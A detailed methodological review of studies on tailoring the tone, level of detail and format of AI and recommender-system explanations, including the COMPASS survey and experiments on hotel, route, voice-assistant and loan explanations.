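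The values of κ matter much more. For the reader who has low attention with 80% probability, if a short text suits low attention and a long one suits high attention, the average κ is 0.9 for the short text and 0.6 for the long one. Even if readers accept short texts 60% of the time and long ones 90%, the short text has the higher utility, 13.6 against 13.2. The designers chose the penalties of 0.75 and 0.5, so in cases like this their assumptions about tired readers outweigh what readers have accepted.

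Vázquez and colleagues demonstrate the system with an invented sequence of events. A non-expert logs in and gets a short, casual list. An AI expert then gets a detailed, formal paragraph. Other AI experts give feedback, which takes the paragraph format from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. For a matched option, the effect on utility is:

- before: r = 30/39 ≈ 0.77, so utility ≈ 16.9
- after: r = 35/93 ≈ 0.38, so utility ≈ 11.3

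The paragraph now has a lower utility than a format nobody has rated, which would have about 13.2, so the system switches to a step-by-step list. At the end of a long day, it predicts that the expert's attention has fallen and changes to a short text with bullet points. This shows that the calculation works as intended, but no real experts rejected those paragraphs.

The feedback also doesn't show which feature of an explanation readers dislike, because they accept or reject the whole text. The AI experts in this scenario were getting detailed, formal paragraphs, so their 49 new rejections could equally be due to the detail or the tone. The demonstration attributes them to the format without explaining how the system would know this.

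The model also assigns utility to each attribute separately. A list has the same utility whether the text is long or short, so COMPASS cannot learn that readers want lists for long explanations and paragraphs for short ones. It also doesn't choose a style in order to learn about the reader. *Not all users are the same* (2021) used the same kind of decision model for a robot that could choose its explanations partly to find out what type of user it was dealing with. In the code Vázquez and colleagues print, the model sets the reader's hidden state once, then fills in the blanks, and learns only from later acceptances and rejections.

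### What readers noticed

The survey tested the explanations but not most of this machinery. Nobody predicted the participants' attention, and the style of the second explanation came from what each participant asked for. Only the first explanation came from the decision model, which at that stage relied on values that the researchers had set from their knowledge of the field. The participants were academics and people from industry, and everybody with the same profile first saw the same combination:

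| Readers | Number | Level of detail | Tone | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 13 | Summary | Casual | Step-by-step list |
| AI experts | 15 | High | Formal | Paragraph |
| Domain experts | 4 | High | Formal | Bullet points |

Every casual text in this stage was also a summary, and only non-experts read it. If non-experts had rated their explanation much higher than AI experts rated theirs, the reason could have been the tone, the level of detail, the format or the readers' profile. Three group averages provide only two independent differences, which is too few to estimate six separate effects (one for tone, one for level of detail, two for format and two for profile), however many people take part.

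Before rating the text, participants said what style they thought it had. In the construction case, 26 of the 32 identified the tone correctly, 19 the level of detail and 14 the format. Guessing would give about 16 correct answers for level of detail and 11 for format, so tone is the only attribute that clearly passes this manipulation check.

Most of the errors about detail came from people mistaking a detailed text for a summary. Of the 19 people who read a text that was meant to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that people had nothing to compare it with, which is plausible. The prompt may also have contributed in the AI experts' case, since it was one of the six that asked for both high detail and a summary. In the agricultural case, 13 of the 19 recognised the detailed text as detailed. The instructions and the readers were the same, so the difference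 probably comes from the texts themselves.

Seven of the 13 people who read a step-by-step list called it bullet points, but this is a minor error because some of the lists mixed numbers with bullet symbols. If we count lists and bullet points as one format, 22 of the 32 answers are correct. The paper describes paragraphs as consistently well recognised, but only 8 of the 15 people who read one identified it correctly. The prompt asked the model to cover three numbered points, which may have led it to write paragraphs that looked like lists.

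The 32 answers also concern only three texts per case, and another run could have produced a tidier paragraph.

### Ratings before and after adaptation

Participants rated how appropriate the detail, tone and format of their first explanation were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and received a second explanation written to match. This time they rated whether each attribute was better, again from 1 to 5. Vázquez and colleagues compared the two ratings for each person and attribute:

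| Readers | Construction: rose / same / fell | Agriculture: rose / same / fell |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| AI experts | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| Domain experts | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

The researchers cautiously interpret the construction results as a sign that adaptation helped non-experts and AI experts. They also report a reversed trend "for non-experts", but the accompanying numbers are for the domain experts, so the wording must be a mistake.

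Even taken at face value, the evidence is weak. The non-experts' ratings for construction rose 16 times and fell 13 times, which is close to an even split. The AI experts' ratings split less evenly, with 21 rises and 10 falls. If those 31 changes had come from 31 different people, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. They came from at most 15 people, which probably makes such a split more likely by chance. The paper reports no significance tests.

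The larger problem is that the two ratings measure different things. A reader might think the formal tone of the first text is ideal and give it a 5. If she asks for a formal tone again and gets it, she can honestly answer 3 or even 1 when asked whether the tone is better, because it is the same. Her rating falls even though she got the tone she wanted both times.

This may be what happened with the domain experts. All four gave the tone of the first construction text a 5, so their ratings could only stay the same or fall, and three fell. All four also gave the format a 5 in the agricultural case, and three of those ratings later fell. Yet almost all of the experts gave a 4 or 5 when asked whether the new explanation had improved their understanding. Across all readers, 26 of the 96 first ratings for construction were already at the maximum.

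In *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013) compared the two kinds of question using questionnaires from 395 rehabilitation patients. Some of the patients said directly whether their sleep, physical functioning and bodily symptoms had improved. These answers correlated only 0.37 to 0.48 with the difference between their ratings before and after treatment. They had almost no relation to the earlier ratings alone, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.15 in size. The COMPASS comparison subtracts an earlier rating from a direct answer about improvement. If the two are as loosely related for writing style as they are for health, people who started high will tend to appear to fall and people who started low will tend to appear to rise, whatever the second text is like.

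The second set of answers is safer to read on its own. In the construction case, 69 of the 96 answers were a 4 or 5 and 8 were a 1 or 2. By this measure, most readers thought the second explanation was better, which is a more favourable result than the 40 rises in the table.

However, nobody received a second explanation that had not been adapted, so the favourable answers may have other causes. Readers had just chosen the style themselves, and one of the questions called the second text "the new explanation". Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people compare pairs of systems that worked identically but differed in colour or font and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the version labelled "new". The pairs included chatbots and search engines, and ratings of the search engines were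 up to 7.1% higher with the "new" label.

Participants may also try to please the researchers. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device or program they believed the interviewer had made, even when the alternative was identical. This pressure is probably weaker in an online form like the one Vázquez and colleagues used, but participants could still see which explanation was supposed to be the improvement.

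The answers about understanding have a further weakness, because participants were reading about the same plan for the second time. Many people would understand a plan better after a second explanation in any style. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that adaptive explanations improve understanding, but they asked participants whether they understood the plan better and did not test them on it.

An earlier study, *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020), did include explanations that were not customised. These stated what the robot would do but not why, so they differed from the personalised ones in content as well as in how well they suited the user.

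The most informative result in the survey comes from the ratings of the first explanation alone. In the construction case, 6 of the 15 AI experts rated its format 1 or 2, while only 2 rated the level of detail that low and 3 the tone. In the agricultural case, 11 of the 15 gave the format a 2. Because the same people answered the same question about each feature of the same text, these ratings suggest that format was what AI experts liked least about these explanations, and that the system's initial choice of format for this group was a poor one. They don't establish that AI experts dislike paragraphs in general, since there was only one text per case and nearly half of the readers of the construction text didn't see it as a paragraph.

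The participants' choices of style might have settled some of this, because choosing a list after reading a paragraph shows a preference fairly directly. Each person made three such choices. The paper reports how people rated the results, but not which styles they chose.

### Guessing who an explanation was for

In a second survey, five academics with a background in computer science read all 72 explanations and said whether each was meant for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They could also answer "unsure". Vázquez and colleagues report that 49.8% of the answers were correct for construction and 62.4% for agriculture, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three profiles.

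The results for the separate profiles are lower:

| Explanation written for | Construction | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Domain expert | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-expert | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Average of the three | 45.2% | 56.7% |

Each profile had the same number of texts, so these averages should match the overall figures. Raters answered "unsure" 11.1% of the time for construction and 11.7% for agriculture. Leaving those answers out would raise the averages to 50.9% and 64.2%, so most of the gap probably comes from treating the "unsure" answers differently.

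The "unsure" option also changes the accuracy expected from guessing. Someone who picks evenly among all four answers is right 25% of the time. Someone who answers "unsure" for 11.1% of the texts and guesses among the other three answers for the rest is right 29.6% of the time. The chance level is 33.3% only after the "unsure" answers are removed. The overall results are well above all three levels, so the raters were not just guessing. For non-experts, however, the construction result is not far above chance and the agricultural one is below it.

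Vázquez and colleagues conclude that explanations for AI experts were easier to recognise in both cases. This is true for the agriculture case, but in the construction case raters most often recognised the explanations for domain experts.

The 90% for AI experts may also partly reflect how raters used the labels. A rater who labels every text as an AI expert's will get all the AI experts' texts right. Psychologists correct for this with an unbiased hit rate, which multiplies the share of a category's items that people identify by the share of their uses of that label that are correct. *Identifying Racial Minorities' Nationality* gives an example in which half the people shown are Australian and a participant answers "Australian" every time. The participant gets all the Australians right, but the corrected score is 0.5.

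For the agricultural texts, the percentages imply that raters correctly chose "AI expert" 54 times out of a possible 60 and chose a wrong profile 57 times in total. If none of the wrong answers was "AI expert", the corrected score stays at 0.90. If all of them were, it is 0.90 × 54/111, or about 0.44. The paper does not report how often raters used each label, but it suggests that phrases such as "Pareto optimality" made many texts seem written for AI experts, which would put the corrected score below 0.90.

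The choice of texts also made the task harder. Six of the twelve non-expert explanations in each case came from prompts that also asked for a formal, technical tone. A rater who decided that such a text was for an AI expert would have read the tone correctly but been marked wrong. The low scores for non-expert texts therefore show that naming the reader in the prompt was often not enough to make the intended audience recognisable when other instructions suggested a different one. They don't show that Gemini cannot write for non-experts. The five raters were all computer scientists, so the study could not establish whether the intended readers would feel that a text suited them.

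### Separating tone, detail and format

In this second survey, the raters saw every tone with every level of detail and every format, so the three attributes were not confounded. Vázquez and colleagues report the answers only by profile, but they put their evaluation results online. If these include the individual answers, anyone could check whether a casual tone or a short text made raters more likely to answer "non-expert", though with only five raters the estimates would be rough.

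Measuring how style affects readers' ratings would require showing readers explanations that vary tone, detail and format in every combination. One way is to explain each of twelve plans in all twelve combinations, using the same description of the reader throughout, which gives 144 texts. Someone would need to correct any texts in which the facts had changed. For format, it would be safer to write one text and arrange its sentences as a paragraph, a numbered list and a bullet list. The prompts for level of detail would also need rewording, because they use "summary" to describe a paragraph.

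Readers should not see the same plan twice, because they would understand it better the second time. Gao, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of smiles*, solved a similar problem with pictures of faces. They gave each of 90 faces five expressions and rotated these across groups of raters, so that each rater saw a face with only one expression but the groups together saw all five. A study of explanations would use twelve reading lists. The first list shows plan 1 in style 1, plan 2 in style 2 and so on, and each later list moves every plan to the next style. Each person reads one list, which contains twelve plans in twelve different styles. The experimenter assigns the lists at random within each profile.

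The effect of tone is then an average over the six combinations of detail and format:

average of [R(formal, detail, format) − R(casual, detail, format)]

where R is the mean rating for a combination. Each comparison holds the detail and format constant, and every reader contributes six ratings of formal texts and six of casual ones. There are also 72 texts in each tone. If texts in the same tone vary as much as in the earlier example, the differences between them add a standard error of only about 0.05 points to the comparison.

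The same ratings would reveal whether the attributes depend on one another. For instance, the researcher could calculate

[R(detailed, list) − R(detailed, paragraph)] − [R(brief, list) − R(brief, paragraph)]

A positive result would mean that the advantage of lists over paragraphs is larger when the explanation is detailed. COMPASS assumes the result is zero, but cognitive load theory gives some reason to expect a positive one. A proper test of the theory would also need questions about the plan itself, such as which robot does the plumbing or what a safer plan would cost.

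Testing the effect of adaptation needs a separate experiment. Readers would rate a first explanation and choose the style they prefer, as in the COMPASS survey. Researchers would then randomly assign half of them to get their chosen style and the other half to get a randomly drawn one. Both groups would read about the same new plan with the same introduction, then rate how appropriate the text was, using the same wording as before. Any advantage from novelty or practice would be equal in both groups, so the difference between their ratings would measure the benefit of getting the chosen style. To compare that benefit between professions, the researchers would need far more than four domain experts.

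## Experiments on tone

The COMPASS survey could not isolate the effect of tone, because it changed the level of detail and the format at the same time. Other researchers have asked a model to rewrite the same text in several tones and had people rate the results.

### Films, hotels and household products

In the largest of these experiments, Okoso and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 15 films, 15 hotels and 15 household products, such as toasters and cameras. The model wrote ten descriptions of each item, half in the voice of the seller and half as customer reviews. It then rewrote every description in six tones:

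| Tone | Definition in the prompt, shortened |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Factual and objective, with no emotion or opinion |
| Attractive | Captivating, with vivid adjectives and storytelling |
| Humorous | Funny, with puns, exaggeration or unexpected twists |
| Romantic | Full of love and longing, with poetic imagery |
| Formal | Polite and professional, with no contractions |
| Simple | Short sentences and easy words that a child would understand |

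One of the invented hotels has private villas for rooms. The neutral version calls them a unique luxury experience, while the humorous one adds that they make Buckingham Palace "look like a budget motel".

Okoso and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 470 who passed an attention test and took at least 15 minutes (151 for films, 170 for hotels and 149 for products). Each person saw 15 items, each with two versions of its description side by side, and so compared every pair of tones once. Participants answered ten questions about which version was better, one on the item's appeal and nine on the seven aims of explanations, with trust split into competence, benevolence and honesty.

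A statistical model turned the answers into a score for each tone on each question, with the neutral tone fixed at zero. A score of β multiplies the odds of a more favourable answer by e^β. The statistically significant scores for the average participant all lie between 0.36 and 0.55. If nobody had called the two versions equal, these scores would mean about 59% to 63% of people preferred that tone to the neutral one.

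The table gives each tone's average score over the ten questions, followed by the number of questions on which it differed significantly from neutral:

| Tone | Films | Hotels | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.30 (1) | 0.36 (6) | 0.31 (2) |
| Romantic | 0.11 (0) | 0.37 (6) | 0.32 (1) |
| Formal | 0.10 (0) | 0.39 (8) | 0.31 (1) |
| Humorous | −0.14 (0) | 0.14 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Simple | −0.17 (0) | −0.01 (0) | −0.17 (0) |

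Okoso and colleagues expected tone to matter most for entertainment, where a bad choice has minor consequences. They conclude instead that it matters most for hotels, which produced 20 of the 25 significant results. The contrast between hotels and products looks much weaker in the average scores. Formal, romantic and attractive texts did nearly as well on average for products as for hotels, although only 4 of their 30 product scores were significant, compared with 20 of 30 for hotels. The product scores were slightly smaller and came from fewer participants, which makes significance harder to reach. The paper does not test whether the domains differ. The gap between films and hotels is more convincing, at least for the romantic and formal tones, whose scores were about a quarter to a third as large for films.

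The tests may also overstate the statistical significance of the results. The model has no term for individual participants, so it treats 15 comparisons by one person as if they came from 15 people.

The texts that participants rated describe an item and make it sound attractive, but they don't mention how a recommender chose it. Okoso and colleagues showed the items at random, so no recommender had chosen them. People still judged that the formal hotel descriptions gave them a better understanding of "what the recommendations are based on", with a score of 0.52. The formal tone therefore raised perceived transparency even though there was no recommendation process to explain. Honesty was the only quality on which no tone had a significant average effect in any domain.

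Some of the preferences may come from content. The prompt for the rewrites specified a tone and a maximum length, but did not tell the model to keep the facts the same. In a separate check, 139 people compared rewritten descriptions with the originals. They found some differences in information for every tone, and to about the same extent. They also judged how detailed each rewrite was, on a scale where 0 means as detailed as the original:

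| Romantic | Attractive | Humorous | Formal | Neutral | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The tones that beat neutral in the main experiment all seemed more detailed than neutral, so readers may have been rewarding the extra detail. However, the humorous texts did not beat neutral, even though they seemed almost as detailed as the romantic ones.

### Age and extroversion

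The same statistical model estimates how a tone's score changes with the reader's age and personality. Okoso and colleagues measured personality with a very short questionnaire on the Big Five traits, which are extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

Age mainly affected judgements of product descriptions. The romantic tone scored 0.49 for persuasiveness among people of average age, about 35. The score fell by 0.29 for roughly every ten years of age, which puts it at 0.20 for a 45-year-old and close to zero in the early fifties. Satisfaction with humorous product descriptions also fell with age, by 0.35 per ten years. For hotels, the only significant age effect was that older people found attractive descriptions less honest.

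Extroverts responded more favourably to several tones. With each standard deviation of extroversion, the humorous tone gained 0.22 to 0.34 on nine of the ten questions about hotels, and 0.28 to 0.35 on six of the ten about films. Extroversion made no significant difference for products. Okoso and colleagues suggest that sociable people like emotionally rich language. That fits the hotel results, but for films the formal tone gained just as much as the humorous one. Since the model compares every tone with neutral, extroverts may instead have disliked the neutral film descriptions.

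A few isolated results, such as a link between neuroticism and dissatisfaction with formal film descriptions, deserve less weight because the analysis tested 350 combinations of tone, reader attribute and question in each domain. It corrected for the number of tests, but some false positives probably remain.

Okoso and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 103 people, using a real-world hotel dataset and a simple personalised recommender. This was more realistic because the recommendations had some basis. The follow-up covered only hotels, so the evidence for differences between domains still comes entirely from the invented items. All of these results concern ratings, but *The Impact of AI Explanation Tone on Decision-Making* (Okoso, Yang and Baba) reports that tone also affected decisions when an AI gave a second opinion.

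### Route advice for a disrupted journey

A traveller whose train has just been cancelled reads an explanation for a different reason than someone browsing hotels. In *Does Tone Matter?*, Vredenborg, Bentvelzen and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of public transport routes, first in discussion groups and then in an experiment.

The study began with three focus groups, with a total of 15 people aged 25 to 42 recruited through personal networks. The participants discussed an ordinary journey and one with a cancelled train. For each, they read an explanation of the recommended route that GPT-4 had rewritten in several tones. The tones were mostly those used by Okoso and colleagues, plus an empathic one that acknowledges the reader's feelings and offers reassurance.

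Many participants liked the authoritative tone, which reminded them of official travel announcements, but one objected to being told that a route was the clear choice: "I will decide what the clear choice [is]." Hedges such as "we think" made people trust the advice less. Participants described the attractive version as sales language, and the romantic one reminded somebody of a computer game. Some found humour inappropriate when they were in a hurry or worried, while others thought it would ease the stress.

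All three groups rejected the empathic tone, saying that a system cannot know how people feel and should not pretend to. "It's just my phone," one participant said. A few participants thought a sympathetic closing line might be comforting when a situation was out of their control.

For the experiment, Vredenborg and colleagues kept four tones and had GPT-5 write five versions of an explanation in each. To check that the tones were recognisable, they asked 32 people to read all 20 texts and pick the tone of each from a list. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than random choices would and 1 when they agree completely. They then used the version of each tone with the highest agreement:

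| Neutral | Authoritative | Empathic | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

This is a much better manipulation check than most studies of tone provide. But choosing the most recognisable version favours texts with a strong tone, so the humorous explanation may have contained more jokes than a designer would want. The lower agreement on the neutral text matches the focus groups, where some people found the neutral, formal and authoritative versions much alike.

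In the experiment itself, 150 other people imagined being Sam, a traveller who likes to arrive quickly, avoid changes and stay out of crowded vehicles. Each participant read about two disruptions, one urgent and one not, and saw an explanation in the same randomly chosen tone both times. They rated six qualities of the explanation from 1 to 7. One text represented each tone, so low ratings for humour could reflect a weak joke rather than a problem with humour in general.

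The humorous text scored lowest on satisfaction, averaging 4.24, compared with 5.26 for the neutral text, 5.28 for the authoritative and 5.31 for the empathic. The authoritative text also scored higher than the humorous one on trust (5.42 against 4.54) and persuasiveness (5.69 against 4.88). Tone had no significant effect on transparency, effectiveness or efficiency, so readers apparently found the humorous explanation about as informative as the others.

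Vredenborg and colleagues suggest that a confident, assertive style improves people's perceptions, but their results support this only in comparison with humour. The authoritative text did not score significantly higher than the neutral one on any measure. On these results, designers have no reason to replace plain wording with commanding wording, which some focus group participants resented.

### Does urgency change the preferred tone?

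Vredenborg and colleagues also conclude that situational context affects tone preferences, and they advise designers to avoid humour and empathy in urgent situations. Urgency lowered ratings on all six qualities, with average satisfaction falling from 5.19 to 4.86. But it would change preferences only if it lowered ratings for some tones more than others, and the test for this interaction across all six qualities was not significant (p = .696).

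The case for a change in preference rests on follow-up comparisons within each tone. These are the averages for satisfaction, with the calm authoritative figure worked out from the other two averages reported for that tone:

| Tone | Calm | Urgent | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.41 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| Authoritative | 5.29 | 5.27 | 0.02 |
| Empathic | 5.57 | 5.05 | 0.52 |
| Humorous | 4.49 | 4.00 | 0.49 |

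The falls for the empathic and humorous texts were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Vredenborg and colleagues take this as a sign that some tones are more sensitive to context than others. However, one significant result and one non-significant result can easily be compatible with the same underlying effect. The falls have to be compared with each other directly. The largest contrast is between the empathic and authoritative texts:

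0.52 − 0.02 = 0.50

The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21 for each fall, and therefore about 0.21 × √2 ≈ 0.30 for the difference between two falls. The difference of 0.50 then has a p-value of roughly 0.09, before correcting for its being the largest of six possible contrasts. The neutral text also fits the account poorly, because its fall is closer to the humorous text's than to the authoritative text's.

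The results still support the advice about humour, since the humorous text came last in both scenarios, but not the advice about empathy. In the urgent scenario, readers were only 0.05 points less satisfied with the empathic explanation than with the neutral one. Vredenborg and colleagues acknowledge that their study could reliably detect only medium-sized interactions, so a smaller one may exist.

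An experiment with spoken explanations also found no interaction. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, showed 140 older adults (average age 66) illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant gives an older man at home routine reminders and emergency alerts, then explains why. GPT-5 wrote the explanations in four manners (warm, blunt, talkative and reserved), and each participant heard only one. The facts and the synthetic voice were the same in all four. When the man should take out the rubbish, the warm assistant says "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the blunt one tells him to take it out now.

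The warm assistant received higher ratings than the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust, likeability and satisfaction with the explanations. The effect sizes, between 0.30 and 0.38, mean that a randomly chosen listener to the warm assistant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen listener to the blunt one about 65% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Listeners found the two assistants equally intelligent. Ratings of the talkative and reserved manners did not differ overall on any measure, even though people in a separate check could tell the two manners apart 88% of the time.

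None of these effects differed reliably between reminders and emergencies. The evidence the assistant cited mattered more in emergencies, where people preferred explanations based on current sensor readings to ones based on earlier conversations.

There was no neutral assistant, so the gap may reflect the harm of bluntness more than the benefit of warmth. Several listeners called the blunt assistant rude or condescending, which suggests the same. The blunt explanations also gave orders where the warm ones made suggestions, so the assistants differed in what they asked of listeners as well as in tone.

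By contrast, a smaller study by the same team, *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), found that the benefits of a warm assistant diminished in emergencies among 70 older adults. The larger experiment had exactly 70 people in its warm and blunt groups, so the two papers may share participants, and it would be unwise to count them as independent. There is no good evidence that urgency reverses people's preferences about tone, and only weak evidence that it narrows the gaps.

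### Empathy in discussion and in ratings

Every focus group rejected the empathic tone, yet it had nominally the highest average satisfaction in the experiment. The two results measure different things. Focus group participants read many versions of one explanation and discussed them together, while readers in the experiment saw only one tone and nobody drew their attention to the sympathy. A sympathetic sentence is conspicuous next to a plain version, and once somebody has objected that a phone has no feelings, others may find it easier to agree.

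The texts also differed. Vredenborg and colleagues used what they had learned from the focus groups to design the explanation for the experiment, and GPT-5 wrote it instead of GPT-4, so it may just have been less cloying than the earlier version. Both scenarios in the experiment also involved a disruption, and a few focus group participants had thought some sympathy might help in that kind of situation.

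The focus groups and the experiment also had different participants. The focus groups were made up of Europeans no older than 42, some of whom guessed that older users would appreciate more warmth. The experiment included people up to age 78 from several continents. Vredenborg and colleagues collected their ages, so they could check whether older participants rated the empathic text higher, but the answer would be imprecise because fewer than 40 people read the text in each tone.

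Finally, the rating questions did not cover the focus groups' main complaint. Someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still think software should not express concern. Asking readers in the experiment directly whether the system's sympathy seemed appropriate would have shown whether they shared the objection. Without that question, the good ratings show that an empathic explanation can satisfy people who see it on its own, but not that they would choose it over a neutral one.

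### Music explanations written for personality types

If extroverts and introverts react differently to tone, a system might do better by matching its style to each reader's personality. Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2025) took a first step towards testing this in *Towards Personality-Aware Explanations for Music Recommendations Using Generative AI*. Their 348 participants, followers of a book review site in Brazil, were mostly women between 26 and 35. Each participant picked some favourite songs, and a recommender used these to choose six more.

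Participants saw only a 50-word explanation of each song, written by GPT-4o, without the title or artist. One explanation covered musical features such as rhythm and instrumentation. Each of the other five gave reasons why the song would suit somebody with one of the Big Five traits. For extroversion, for example, GPT-4o had to explain why the song was a good choice for a sociable, talkative person without using those words.

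People picked the explanation they liked best, which decided the song they would hear next. They chose the one about musical features most often, and significantly more often than those written for conscientious, open or extroverted people. They also rated every explanation from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to add the song to a playlist, for quality, and for how well the song matched their taste:

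| Explanation | Playlist | Quality | Match with taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical features | 4.07 | 4.35 | 4.15 |
| Neuroticism | 4.13 | 4.33 | 4.16 |
| Agreeableness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.09 |
| Extroversion | 4.01 | 4.32 | 4.03 |
| Openness | 3.89 | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.91 |

The explanation for conscientious people did worst, but the averages in each column differ by at most about 0.3 points. The songs should have suited people's tastes equally well on average, whichever explanation came with them, but their perceived match ranged from 3.91 to 4.16. The wording therefore changed what people expected of a song they had not heard.

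These explanations differ in more than tone. One written for conscientious people recommends a song for its "meticulously structured" harmony and for helping listeners to focus. The neuroticism versions offer comfort and relief, and their vocabulary fits a calm person better than an anxious one. Alves and colleagues attribute that vocabulary to ChatGPT's tendency to avoid negative language. Focus and comfort are different reasons for listening to a song, and the preference for comfort may reflect what people usually want from music. People choosing music for studying might well rank the explanations differently.

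The experiment cannot show whether matching the wording to the reader helps, because Alves and colleagues did not compare readers' preferences with their personalities, a comparison they leave to future work. They found an average preference among all readers, which would be a reason to use the same popular wording for everybody.

### What depends on the domain and the reader

Humour produced the most consistent results. It did not significantly outperform a neutral tone for the average reader in any of the 30 comparisons by Okoso and colleagues (ten questions in each of three domains), and it came last for route advice. Formal or authoritative wording is a safer choice, but its advantage over neutral wording appeared mainly for hotels and was absent for routes. The effect of emotional language depends more on the domain. Romantic and attractive descriptions did well for hotels, where readers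 expect promotional language, but travellers in the focus groups found the same tones out of place.

Tone seems to affect liking and trust more reliably than judgements of how informative or intelligent an explanation is. The hotel descriptions are an exception, since tone also raised their ratings for transparency and efficiency. Okoso and colleagues showed people two tones side by side, whereas Vredenborg and Mathur showed each person only one, and research on fluency predicts larger effects when people can compare. This could explain why their results differ, but it is a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways.

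The findings about age are compatible, although they seem to conflict. The older participants who liked romance and jokes less were often only in their forties, and they were reading about toasters and cameras. The people in their sixties who preferred a warm assistant were comparing it with a rude one. Personality may matter in that comparison too, since the smaller study by Mathur and colleagues found that agreeable people marked the blunt assistant down more.

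None of these experiments randomly assigned readers to a tone that did or didn't suit their personality, but the hotel results suggest extroversion as a trait to test. The average reader's satisfaction score was 0.36 for the formal tone and 0.23 for the attractive tone. The attractive tone's score rose by 0.37 with each standard deviation of extroversion, while the formal tone's did not change significantly. The model therefore predicts a score of 0.60 for attractive descriptions among readers one standard deviation more extroverted than average, and −0.14 among those one standard deviation less extroverted. If that is right, extroverts should prefer the attractive tone and introverts the formal one. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the two tones within each group.

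## Experiments on level of detail and format

Most of the tone experiments asked readers only for their opinions. Experiments on level of detail and format have more often measured effort and understanding too, and an explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone may enjoy a long explanation but work hard to read it and understand no more than a person who read a short one.

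### Three levels of detail

Chatti and colleagues ran their study before ChatGPT appeared, and no language model wrote their explanations. Their system recommended tweets to researchers, based on the topics of their publications, and could explain each recommendation at three levels:

| Level | What the reader saw |
|---|---|
| Basic | The reader's interests highlighted in the tweet, with an overall similarity score |
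| Intermediate | A coloured grid showing how closely each interest matched each keyword in the tweet |
| Advanced | The steps of the algorithm, illustrated with example data |

Thirty-one people rated all three levels on the seven aims of explanations. They also filled in questionnaires about six personal characteristics, including need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

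People who enjoy effortful thinking were less satisfied with the advanced level, which gave the fullest explanation, than with either of the others. People used to reading charts trusted the intermediate level most, while people less used to them trusted the explanations more at each higher level. People who were slow to take up new technology rated the advanced level lowest for effectiveness, efficiency and scrutability.

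Of the 15 comments that criticised the advanced level, 12 came from people high in need for cognition, who complained about tiny lettering and a picture that stayed the same for every tweet. They may have been disappointed because they wanted more detail about their own recommendation and got a general illustration instead. The three levels differed in layout and use of personal data as well as in the amount of information, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of detail.

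The statistical evidence is also weak. The study tested whether each of six characteristics changed how people rated the levels on each of seven aims, which makes 42 tests. Six results were statistically significant, with p-values from .030 to .048. Chance alone would produce about two, and none of the six would remain significant after the usual corrections for so many tests.

The participants were clearer about wanting to choose how much detail to see. Of the 26 who commented on having several levels, 23 found the choice helpful. One participant expected to want more detail when the system made a mistake, which fits Grice's idea that the right amount of information depends on the purpose.

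### Reasons for advertisements and loans

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had people choose between explanations instead of rating them. Each question described an imagined person, such as Vero, who sees a fashion advertisement online. Respondents read two explanations of why she saw it and said which they would prefer in her place. The explanations differed in three ways:

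- **Complexity:** they gave three factors or six.
- **Specificity:** the factors were specific, such as a particular website, or general, such as an interest in fashion.
- **Format:** they ranked the factors behind the decision, or gave a counterfactual, which says what would have led to a different decision.

"Format" here means the kind of reason given, not the arrangement of the text. In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of advertisements and refused loans. In the second, 960 people judged explanations of granted and refused loans.

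Respondents preferred six factors to three for both advertisements and loans. The analysis gives every option a score, and a gap of *d* between two options means that the average respondent picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

In the first study, the gap in preference between explanations with six factors and those with three was 0.65 for advertisements and 0.92 for loans. The average respondent would therefore choose a six-factor explanation over an otherwise equally attractive three-factor one about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans. In the second study, the preference for six factors was significant in every condition except refusals of small loans.

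People preferred specific factors in explanations of loan decisions but general ones in explanations of advertisements. Ramon and colleagues attribute this to people thinking abstractly early in a purchase and concretely later on. Another possible reason is that people dislike being reminded exactly which websites a company has seen them visit.

Counterfactuals were unpopular for advertisements and granted loans, but for refused loans they did about as well as rankings. This makes sense because a refused applicant can use the information that a higher income would have changed the result, while a successful applicant has little reason to care what would have led to a refusal.

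Respondents also took a short test of whether they think past the first answer that comes to mind. High scorers preferred specific factors in loan decisions more strongly than low scorers did, but in the first study their preference for six factors over three was not reliably stronger. Reflective readers may therefore care more about the kind of detail than the amount.

Participants made these choices on behalf of an imagined person, and the study did not test whether six factors helped people understand a decision. Everybody in the same condition answered the same six questions, so an odd example could have affected the results considerably. Participants preferred six factors to three, but the study doesn't show at what point they would stop preferring more, because no explanation had ten or twenty.

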